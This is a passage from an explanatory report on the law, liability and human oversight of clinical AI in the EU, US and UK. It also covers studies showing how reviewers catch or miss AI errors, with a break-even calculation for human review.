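| Systems | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
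|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already on the market |

According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), most AI devices that need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products, fall into the second row. The third row covers whole product types, so a manufacturer that sold one unit of a model before the date can go on selling identical units under the old rules. Two hospitals could therefore use equally risky software in 2029, with only one of them under Article 26. A public hospital should ask its lawyers whether it counts as a public authority, because that decides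 whether the 2030 date applies to it.

A duty on AI literacy, meaning staff's understanding of AI, has applied to providers and deployers since February 2025. The July amendment softened it, so a hospital must take measures to support literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendment does not weaken Article 26, under which the people who oversee a high-risk system will need to be competent.

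Two further changes could alter the duties before they take effect. First, the European Commission must specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers need not meet some requirements twice. It may limit Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26. Second, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the Act's list of product laws. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, so neither Article 14 nor Article 26 would apply to medical devices.

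The July amendment did not change how the Act applies to devices. Its requirements remain directly applicable to them, as Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, confirms in its statement *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*. But the proposal is still under consideration as part of a wider revision of device law. Parliament's public health committee largely kept that revision, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and the full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026). A hospital writing an agreement now would do well to meet Article 26 anyway, since a careful hospital would carry out most of its duties even if no law required them.

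### Device law and data protection already apply in the EU

Device law still applies during the delay. A manufacturer must show that its software is safe and performs well for a stated intended purpose. A hospital that uses the product for something else can no longer rely on that evidence, and if it changes the intended purpose, it may take on the manufacturer's legal obligations. An example of this scope creep is a department that starts discharging patients based on the output of a tool approved only to order the queue.

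The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions directly, and the July amendment leaves it unaffected. Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are narrower for health data, which can be used in such decisions only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Even then, the organisation must protect the patient's rights and interests, normally by letting the patient express a view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

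In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it. SCHUFA, the German company that calculated the score, had argued that the bank made the decision and SCHUFA only supplied a number. The ruling makes it hard to argue that the word "solely" lets any human click avoid the rule.

A court could apply the SCHUFA reasoning to the coordinator described earlier, who passes on only the 12 valve-surgery referrals with the lowest predicted mortality. The score determines the result for the eight patients who never reach a surgeon, even though the hospital would say that a person chose. Nobody knows how far the SCHUFA reasoning extends in medicine, since the case concerned loans. The safest response is to make sure that someone with the authority to refer the patient on considers more than the score in each case.

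### When decision support is a medical device in the US

US federal law has no equivalent of Article 26. Its main dividing line is whether the software is a medical device at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support, and the FDA explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it revised in January 2026. Software escapes device regulation if it meets four conditions:

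1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or a pattern from a system that acquires signals, such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it.

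The retinal image reader fails the first condition, and so would DERM, because both analyse images. A chatbot that gives patients a diagnosis fails the third, since patients aren't health professionals. The kidney model might qualify for the exclusion if it only raises a flag for a doctor to consider at the next round, and shows the laboratory values and the reasoning. The automatic pause on gentamicin would not qualify, because it does more than recommend.

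The fourth condition makes the clinician's review legally important. The FDA wants the software or its labelling to explain in plain language the intended use and patients, the input data, how the method works, how well it performed in testing, and which of the patient's own details matter or are missing. Software for time-critical decisions normally fails this condition because a professional with seconds to act doesn't have time for the review. The January revision relaxed the FDA's approach to software that recommends one option instead of several. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for that reason alone.

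Congress saw no need for the FDA to check software if a competent professional can check its reasoning. But this condition concerns how the manufacturer designs and presents the software. It does not require doctors to do the review or hospitals to leave time for it. "Not a medical device" therefore means that the FDA has not examined the product, which is a reason for the hospital to test it more thoroughly. Many tools that influence care are in this position, including emergency department risk scores that hospitals have built themselves.

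### State laws that reserve decisions to clinicians

Some US states have gone further than the federal government by reserving particular decisions for licensed people. Three laws from 2024 and 2025 do this in different ways.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires that a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not AI, make any health insurer's decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The law restricts refusals more tightly than approvals, which makes sense where a wrong refusal is the main danger to patients.

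Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, prohibits AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapeutic communication with clients. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates, so a clinic can't audit a sample of plans instead, however good the audit results are.

A Texas law in force since September 2025 lets practitioners use AI to support diagnosis within the scope of their licence, but requires them to review the records the AI creates and tell patients that they are using it. Of the three laws, this one leaves a hospital the most freedom, because it doesn't specify at what point the clinician sees the AI's output.

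More rules are coming. Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026) counts hundreds of state bills on health AI since 2024, and reports that Washington State's medical commission is drafting a policy that only humans can hold a medical licence. Some states are also loosening rules. Utah, for example, waives requirements for its pilot programs. Federal proposals to restrict state regulation of AI could override some of these laws. A health system that works in several states has to check the rules for each site, and may find it simpler to follow the strictest ones everywhere.

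### The UK's 2026 proposals

The UK has no general AI act, but device law, professional regulation and data protection law apply. Parliament amended data protection law in 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it, and the law still tightly restricts significant decisions of this kind when they use health data. This is one reason the consent that NHS patients give before DERM analyses their images matters, particularly at trusts where the software discharges patients on its own.

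In September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, set up a National Commission to propose a regulatory framework better suited to AI. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The respondents were not a random sample. In *AI in healthcare*, the law firm Browne Jacobson summarises the overall finding as favouring significant reform without a complete overhaul.

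The Commission published its recommendations in September 2026. Two of the four main ones are staged authorisation and continuous monitoring, according to Healthcare Today's *NHS doctor-led blueprint for AI use in healthcare issues safe adoption* (2026). Staged authorisation would give patients earlier access to promising products while restrictions still apply. Monitoring would continue for as long as a product is in use. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission reasons that the existing approach suits static products that can be assessed once, whereas AI products may change quickly and perform differently from one setting to another.

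These proposals are not law. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* explains that the agency has to work with government and other regulators on whether and how to implement them. A British hospital can still prepare by collecting the monitoring data now, which it will need for its own decisions anyway.

### What professional bodies expect

Professional bodies can't change the law, but medical boards can discipline doctors, and courts may consider professional guidance when deciding what a reasonable doctor would have done.

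The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license US physicians. Under its 2024 policy, the boards hold physicians accountable for how they use AI and leave regulation of the tools to others. *FSMB Recommendations for the Ethical Integration of AI in Healthcare*, a summary of that policy, describes physicians as ultimately responsible for harm from AI use, to a degree that depends on the tool's risk and how closely its work resembles medical practice. Physicians should also be able to explain what they do with an AI recommendation and why.

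That policy assumes that a physician is using the tool, so it fits badly when software diagnoses patients or renews prescriptions unsupervised. The FSMB later asked a working group to examine AI that operates with little or no direct supervision. Its recommendations call for tighter oversight and accountability for such products (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*), but they are not binding until individual state boards adopt them. In July 2026, the campaign group Public Citizen had asked the FSMB for a stricter rule, under which diagnoses, prescriptions and treatment recommendations should remain attributable to a licensed clinician. That would give patients someone to complain to, but thousands of decisions could be attributed to a doctor who never saw them.

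The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, published a framework for agentic AI in October 2026. According to Bruce's *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (2026), the framework's central principle is that AI must be backed by evidence before it is given clinical authority, and the framework uses four questions to guide liability and licensure. The principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to widen the software's role. It is compatible with Liu and Liu's autonomy levels, since a hospital could require separate evidence for each task and action before moving it from A2 to A3.

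AMIA, the US association for medical informatics, is more specific about who should oversee what. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* calls "human in the loop" widely endorsed but poorly defined, and replaces it with four loops:

| Loop | What people oversee |
|---|---|
| Design | How clinicians and patients help to create and refine the tool |
| Clinical | Who receives the output, how it appears, and whether clinicians accept, change or override it |
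| Governance | Which tools the hospital deploys, who approves them and on what evidence |
| Learning | Who monitors performance, manages updates and answers for changes in the model |

AMIA argues that having a clinician check the output is not enough, because clinicians are trained in medicine, not computation, and have limited information during a visit. It wants oversight to increase with the potential for harm, and prefers consistent federal law to differing state rules. The four loops help a hospital find unassigned work. Many hospitals can name the doctor in the clinical loop, but fewer could say who decides whether a software update needs a new test.

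### How a clinician can carry blame without control

Courts usually judge doctors by what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. A patient cannot sue the software but can sue its maker, and may then have to show what was wrong with a product that few people can inspect. The doctor is easier to sue because the doctor's decision is in the notes, even when the maker or the hospital could more easily have prevented the harm. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

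*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, The BMJ, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary and potentially harmful procedure. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the decision, justify not doing a biopsy and reassure the patient. They may also be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool was right.

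Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that relying on clinicians to oversee AI shifts responsibility for its safety from developers to doctors. Clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention, and oversight also requires them to detect errors in systems whose reasoning they can't see. According to the paper, the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve outputs before anyone acts on them. However, Article 14 of the EU AI Act is less strict than that.

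The endocrinologist has some control, because they have seen the nodule and are trained to judge it. But they are unfairly discouraged from using that control, because disagreeing with the software brings paperwork and legal risk, while agreeing has no immediate consequences for them. Other clinicians have less control, such as a GP who receives only a risk score, with no image or explanation to check it against. Doctors should still carry some liability, since without it they would have less reason to look at the nodule carefully. These points support dividing the liability and reducing the paperwork and legal risk of a reasonable override.

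Doctors may eventually also risk blame for not using AI at all. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) propose the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which a validated tool is so established, accessible and integrated into care that professionals can reasonably be expected to consider it. Whether a tool has reached that point would depend on the country and the clinic. A radiologist whose hospital never bought the software shouldn't be held responsible for its absence, although the hospital might be.

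### How jurors judge doctors who follow or override AI

Few cases about clinical AI have reached a verdict, so the best evidence on how jurors might react comes from experiments. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave a representative sample of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios. In each, the AI recommended standard or non-standard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants then judged the physician.

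Participants judged physicians more favorably for accepting an AI's recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it, but physicians who rejected an unusual recommendation and gave standard care gained no similar protection. Participants seemed to give credit both for standard treatment and for following the software. This undermines the common assumption that a doctor is always legally safest ignoring an unusual recommendation, though the participants were judging short written cases, not real trials.

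In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,334 US adults to versions of a lawsuit in which a radiologist had overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the role of the AI differed.

| What participants learned | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
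|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Overriding a correct AI made the radiologist look considerably worse than working without one. Agreeing with a wrong AI gave little or no protection. When participants in the bleed case also learned how often the AI's alarms were false, the share who sided with the patient after an override fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. The effect was smaller in the cancer case.

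These participants decided alone and online, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides and deliberates. Most justified overrides never lead to a lawsuit because no one comes to harm. The experiments also measure opinions about blame, which need not match the law. But doctors who expect such reactions have a reason to follow every alarm. With the kidney model described earlier, nearly half of the flagged patients would not develop the injury, so following every alarm to avoid blame would lead to many unnecessary treatment changes. A hospital can reduce the pressure by recording the tool's false-alarm rate on its own patients and keeping it available, so that doctors who have to defend an override can show that overrides are a normal part of using the tool.

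### When makers accept liability

Some companies that sell autonomous products have taken on part of the risk. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the LumineticsCore retinal reader, accepts responsibility for the accuracy of its diagnosis when a clinic uses the product as labelled, and carries malpractice insurance. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in one of Utah's pilots, obtained a malpractice policy that covers the AI. Both examples fit a 2019 AMA policy under which developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for misdiagnosis and must accept it. The same policy assigns liability to an organisation that mandates AI use in a way that prevents others from reducing the risk.

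Such promises cover less than they may appear to. If a clinic photographs a patient whom the label excludes, or never books the appointment after a "refer" result, the company can reasonably say that its product worked. Insurance policies also have limits, and a start-up may no longer exist when a missed cancer is discovered. A hospital should read the exclusions and ask whether the promise still holds after an update or a change of camera.

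European law is moving in the same direction with a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. Member states have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Manufacturers of products placed on the market after that date will be liable for harm from defects even if they weren't at fault. Patients will still have to prove the defect and its link to the harm, although courts may presume either if it is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons. A wrong prediction doesn't automatically make a tool defective, since even a good tool misses some cases.

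### A test for matching answerability to power

Pan and colleagues' rule that accountability should be proportional to operational control is hard to apply in a meeting. One way to make it practical is to take the most likely serious error and list everyone who could have prevented it, given the information, time and permission they would actually have had. A second list, of everyone who would face a complaint, a lawsuit or a licensing inquiry over the error, should largely match the first.

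Suppose the kidney software pauses gentamicin at three in the morning for a patient with an infected heart valve, and nobody notices until the day team arrives. The manager who approved the automatic pause, the analyst who configured it without an alert, and perhaps the vendor could have prevented this. But the nurse, whose initials are missing beside the dose, and the resident, who was responsible for the ward but received no message, are the ones in trouble.

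The nurse and the resident are only on the second list, so they can be blamed for pauses they don't control. The hospital can give them control by paging the resident whenever the software pauses a dose and letting the nurse lift the pause. If it can't do that, it should state in writing that the institution answers for unannounced pauses. The manager is only on the first list and has power over the rule without having to answer for it. The hospital could make the lists match more closely by naming the manager as the rule's owner and requiring them to review every pause that delays treatment.

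The test depends on an honest first list. Someone who could have caught the error only by recalculating every dose on a 30-bed ward doesn't belong on it, because no competent colleague would have had time. A contract can settle how the vendor and hospital share the cost of a claim, but it can't stop a patient from suing the doctor or a medical board from opening an inquiry. Money paid under an indemnity doesn't restore a licence, so giving clinicians real control is usually a better remedy for them.

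| Matter | Legal minimum | Professional expectation | Local choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each case | Required where the product's conditions or a law such as Illinois's demand it | Physicians can give a rationale for their use of AI (FSMB) | Whether to require approval where no rule does, and when the clinician sees the output |
| Oversight | In the EU, competent people with authority and support, once Article 26 applies | The right experts in all four loops (AMIA) | Who does it on each shift, and how many cases they get |
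| Wider role for the AI | Must stay within the intended purpose and data protection law | Authority earned through evidence (AMA) | How much evidence, from which patients |
| Stopping the system | In the EU, suspension when use may present a risk, once Article 26 applies | Continuous monitoring (AMIA) | Who can stop it at night, and what replaces it |
| Liability | National or state rules on negligence and defective products | Developers accept liability for autonomous systems (AMA) | Insurance, indemnities and named owners of each rule |

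## Whether the human reviewer can catch the AI's errors

Naming a reviewer establishes who must answer questions after a mistake, but doesn't ensure that person can prevent one. Most of the arrangements described so far rely on someone noticing when the software is wrong, so review is feasible only if the people on duty can do that. A hospital can check this by inspecting their working conditions and then measuring how many errors they correct and how many they introduce.

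### Four conditions for effective review

In a 2026 commentary, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that a clinician's involvement does not by itself amount to meaningful oversight. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists the four conditions they set. Reviewers need to know the system, have enough time to check its output, have the authority to question its advice, and be able to step in when it is wrong. They want organisations to plan for these conditions from procurement to decommissioning instead of relying on individual vigilance.

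A hospital can check all four on the ward, preferably with the staff who will do the reviewing, and during difficult night shifts as well as quiet mornings.

| Condition | Check on the ward | A failing result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Ask reviewers on different shifts what the tool does badly and what it can't see | They can operate it but can't name one weakness |
| Time | Divide the minutes a reviewer has on the busiest shift by the number of outputs, and compare this with how long a careful check takes | The check takes three minutes and the reviewer has one |
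| Authority | Find the last few people who overruled the tool and ask what happened next | Nobody has dared to, or those who did had to defend themselves to a manager |
| Ability to intervene | Have a reviewer stop a dummy order at night, and time it | The order takes effect before the reviewer can reach it |

The rural clinic's ophthalmologist fails the time check because the task takes three minutes and only 48 seconds are available. Hurry also makes people check less. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 synthesis of research in aviation, medicine and the military, in which Parasuraman and Manzey found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when their mental workload is high.

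A reviewer may meet some of the conditions and fail others. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, which uses newborn discharge as its test case, found that staff who recognised or escalated a concern did not necessarily control the final decision. Similarly, the nurse in the gentamicin example can see that the dose is due and has time to query the pause, but can't lift it. A signature can hide this problem. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* points out that a required signature documents a checkpoint but does not demonstrate effective oversight.

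Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions can't see some failures. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the example of a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. The model missed about two thirds of sepsis episodes, but clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time and couldn't see the pattern. Someone has to check pooled data to find failures like this.

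### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Good working conditions make it possible to catch errors, but people still miss them. In a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model.

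*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians who received flawed AI advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the comparison group. But the comparison group had good advice on every case, so part of the gap comes from help the other group didn't get. The trial can't show how often wrong advice drew physicians away from an answer they would have reached alone.

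In a Spanish simulation, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and showed the doctor possible diagnoses. In the others, it ran unseen. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't, and the difference could be due to chance. Because difficult cases mislead both people and software, a hospital that counts every agreement with a wrong output as automation bias will overestimate the bias.

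The assistant still helped overall. Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, although consultations using it took about 11% longer.

#### Earlier imaging experiments

Sánchez describes the best-known earlier experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Wrong suggestions were far more common than in real products, and no patient's care depended on the answers, so the experiment shows that experts are susceptible to wrong suggestions but not how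 often they go wrong in practice.

Software can also mislead reviewers when it flags nothing. In an eye-tracking study of ten NHS breast-screening readers, median sensitivity for cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This is a particular problem when the software interrupts only if it detects a possible error, because the reviewer may take no alert as reassurance.

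Some of this problem also arises with human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and the advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. A second human opinion is therefore a safer check if the second person hasn't heard the first person's answer.

### When the pair does worse than the AI alone

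Studies of language models usually find that a clinician working with AI does better than the clinician alone but not better than the AI alone, although people often assume the pair will beat both. In an early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and did not find that GPT-4 improved their performance. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those with conventional resources only, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

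Later designs gained more from combining clinicians with AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had the clinician and the AI assess each case separately, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. In the trial of 70 clinicians, accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave a second opinion, and 75% with conventional resources, according to Everett and colleagues' summary of the results. However, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), the trial did not show that the collaboration was better than the AI alone.

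The pattern isn't universal. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, found that clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone, and called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI rarely make up fully for each other's weaknesses. Results are more encouraging in image reading, including in the Swedish mammography trial, though that trial had no AI-only group.

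These studies mostly used written cases, which contain all the relevant information in a form that suits a language model. On a ward, somebody first has to notice that the patient is confused or that a relative looks worried. The AI's advantage on written cases may therefore shrink or disappear in a real clinic. But when a reviewer has only the information the software has, as when approving a draft on a screen, the written cases are a fair model of the job.

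#### A study that shows where the advantage goes

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions. After answering, they saw the response of CORA, an AI assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

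The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians kept or found the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, but ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right. This left 36 more errors than if they had accepted CORA's answer every time.

### The break-even calculation

The same bookkeeping works for any review. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. Let *d* be the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer replaces with the right answer, and let *f* be the false override rate, the share of right outputs that the reviewer replaces with a wrong answer. In a large number of cases, review removes *e* × *d* errors per case and adds (1 − *e*) × *f*. If all errors do equal harm, review reduces errors only when

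*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

If a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs, the value of the review depends on how often the AI is wrong.

| In 1,000 cases | AI wrong in 4% | AI wrong in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 40 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer fixes | 20 | 5 |
| Errors the reviewer creates | about 19 | about 20 |
| Errors after review | about 39 | about 25 |
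| *d*/*f* needed to break even | 24 | 99 |

The reviewer's *d*/*f* is 25 in both columns. At a 4% error rate, 1,000 reviews reduce the number of errors reaching patients by about one. At 1%, the same reviewer more than doubles the number of errors, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly override. A reviewer who catches half of the errors would have to keep false overrides to about 0.5% to break even at the 1% error rate.

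In the CORA study, the AI was wrong on 12.5% of questions (*e*). Physicians corrected 34% of its wrong answers (*d*) and changed 10% of its right answers to wrong ones (*f*). The ratio of *d* to *f* was a little over 3, well below the 7 needed for review to break even. The physicians used a fairly weak model, Llama-4 Scout. On a larger set of similar questions, the same assistant running on GPT-5 was right 93% of the time, which would raise the break-even ratio to about 13. Upgrading the model can therefore turn a useful review into a harmful one, even if the reviewer's *d* and *f* stay the same.

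Oversight should be measured by how many of the AI's errors reviewers correct, rather than how many they suspect. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some saw GPT-4's diagnosis, which was right in 80% of cases, with step-by-step reasoning. This group rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses and fewer than 10% of the right ones, but still scored lower than the model alone. Per 100 cases, they rejected about 14 of the 20 wrong diagnoses and 5 to 7 of the 80 right ones. To score lower than the model, they must have found the right answer in no more than about half of those 14 cases. Reviewers who suspect an error but can't work out the correct diagnosis need a colleague they can consult.

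#### Unequal harms

A missed AI error and a false override seldom do equal harm. If a missed error does *h* times as much harm, the required ratio falls to (1 − *e*)/(*e* × *h*). Suppose the AI clears people of cancer, and a missed cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary appointment. At a 1% error rate, the required *d*/*f* is then 9.9 instead of 99, and the reviewer with a ratio of 25 is well worth having. That reviewer's benefits and harms would balance if a missed cancer were only about four times as bad.

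The weight given to each kind of error can also count against human review. If the AI recommends urgent treatment and the reviewer sometimes wrongly blocks it, the false override may be the worse error. Hospitals should choose the weight before they see the test results, since it is easy to find a number that justifies their existing arrangement. Patients should have a say too, because both kinds of error affect them.

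#### The reviewer's time

Review also takes time that the doctor could spend helping other patients. At three minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 50 hours. If a false override counts as one unit of harm and a missed cancer as ten, the reviewer prevents about 181 units of harm at a 4% error rate, or 3.6 per hour, but only 0.6 per hour at a 1% error rate. If the same doctor could prevent one unit per hour by seeing patients from the waiting list, review is worthwhile at the 4% error rate but not at 1%.

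Nobody can measure these units precisely, but the calculation is still useful because a hospital has to state how bad each error is and what else the reviewer could be doing. Committees otherwise don't examine either question when they add a sign-off to be safe.

### What makes reviewers better or worse

Automation bias leads reviewers to accept AI outputs they should have corrected, while excessive distrust leads them to override outputs that were correct. A measure that reduces one problem can worsen the other, so explanations, training and alerts should not be judged by whether they increase clinicians' trust in the tool.

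#### Explanations

Explanations affect which answers reviewers accept, and they can make wrong answers convincing. In the CORA study, when CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's answer in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. This last gap is large enough to matter, although the numbers are small and the citations weren't randomly assigned.

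The format of an explanation also affects whether reviewers catch the AI's errors. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses were right only 2.5 points more often, a difference that could be due to chance. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63–80% of cases, compared with about 30% for wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth.

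However, GPT-4 itself was right 80% of the time when it reasoned step by step, while the top item on its lists was right 65% of the time. Among cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, so requiring that format everywhere would be premature.

*AI Consilium* describes an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from systematically biased recommendations. Sánchez offers a plausible reason why AI has helped more with mammograms and colonoscopies than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can check a highlighted spot by looking at it, but checking a fluent diagnostic argument takes much the same work as making the diagnosis. Nobody has tested this directly. Still, a hospital comparing products would benefit from asking how long it takes to check an explanation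 against the record. A citation that opens at the relevant sentence is much more useful than one that opens a 200-page guideline.

#### Training and warnings

The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, and wrong advice still misled them. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it shows that the training was insufficient but not that it was useless. Inexperience seems to add to the risk. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that young pathologists were the most vulnerable to over-reliance and recommends teaching them about AI's limitations early.

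Prompts at the moment of decision may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had deliberately put errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's overall benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating three other language models gave it. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

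The traffic light probably had more effect than the general figure, though the trial tested them only together. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an earlier chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after a warning that the system was unreliable. A light that flags a particular recommendation gives the reviewer a reason to recheck it. But the light will stay green when all the models make the same mistake. In a real clinic, where few recommendations are wrong, physicians could also come to rely on the light instead of the advice.

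#### Too many alerts

Frequent false alarms tend to make reviewers distrust the AI. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, found that only 18.5% agreed that false alerts from a tool for detecting bleeding in the brain were rare enough to be acceptable. A third thought the extra time spent on false alerts outweighed the tool's benefits. Half trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only 3.1% trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

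If the survey respondents behave as they answered, the tool can rarely serve its main purpose, correcting their mistakes. Their attitude may still be reasonable for this particular tool, and a survey can't show how many real bleeds they would dismiss.

The break-even formula shows why override rates are a poor measure of this problem. Suppose 10 of 100 alerts are right. A reviewer who dismisses all 100 removes 90 false alarms and misses 10 patients, which counts as excellent reviewing if the two harms are equal. It is harmful only if a missed patient is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, which is surely true of a bleed in the brain. Telling such a reviewer to take alerts seriously will have little effect until the alerts are fewer and more accurate.

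### Whether reviewers lose the skill to review

A reviewer who can catch the AI's errors today may not be able to in two years, because people lose skills they stop using. The evidence for this in medicine is mixed, and the two main studies are of colonoscopy.

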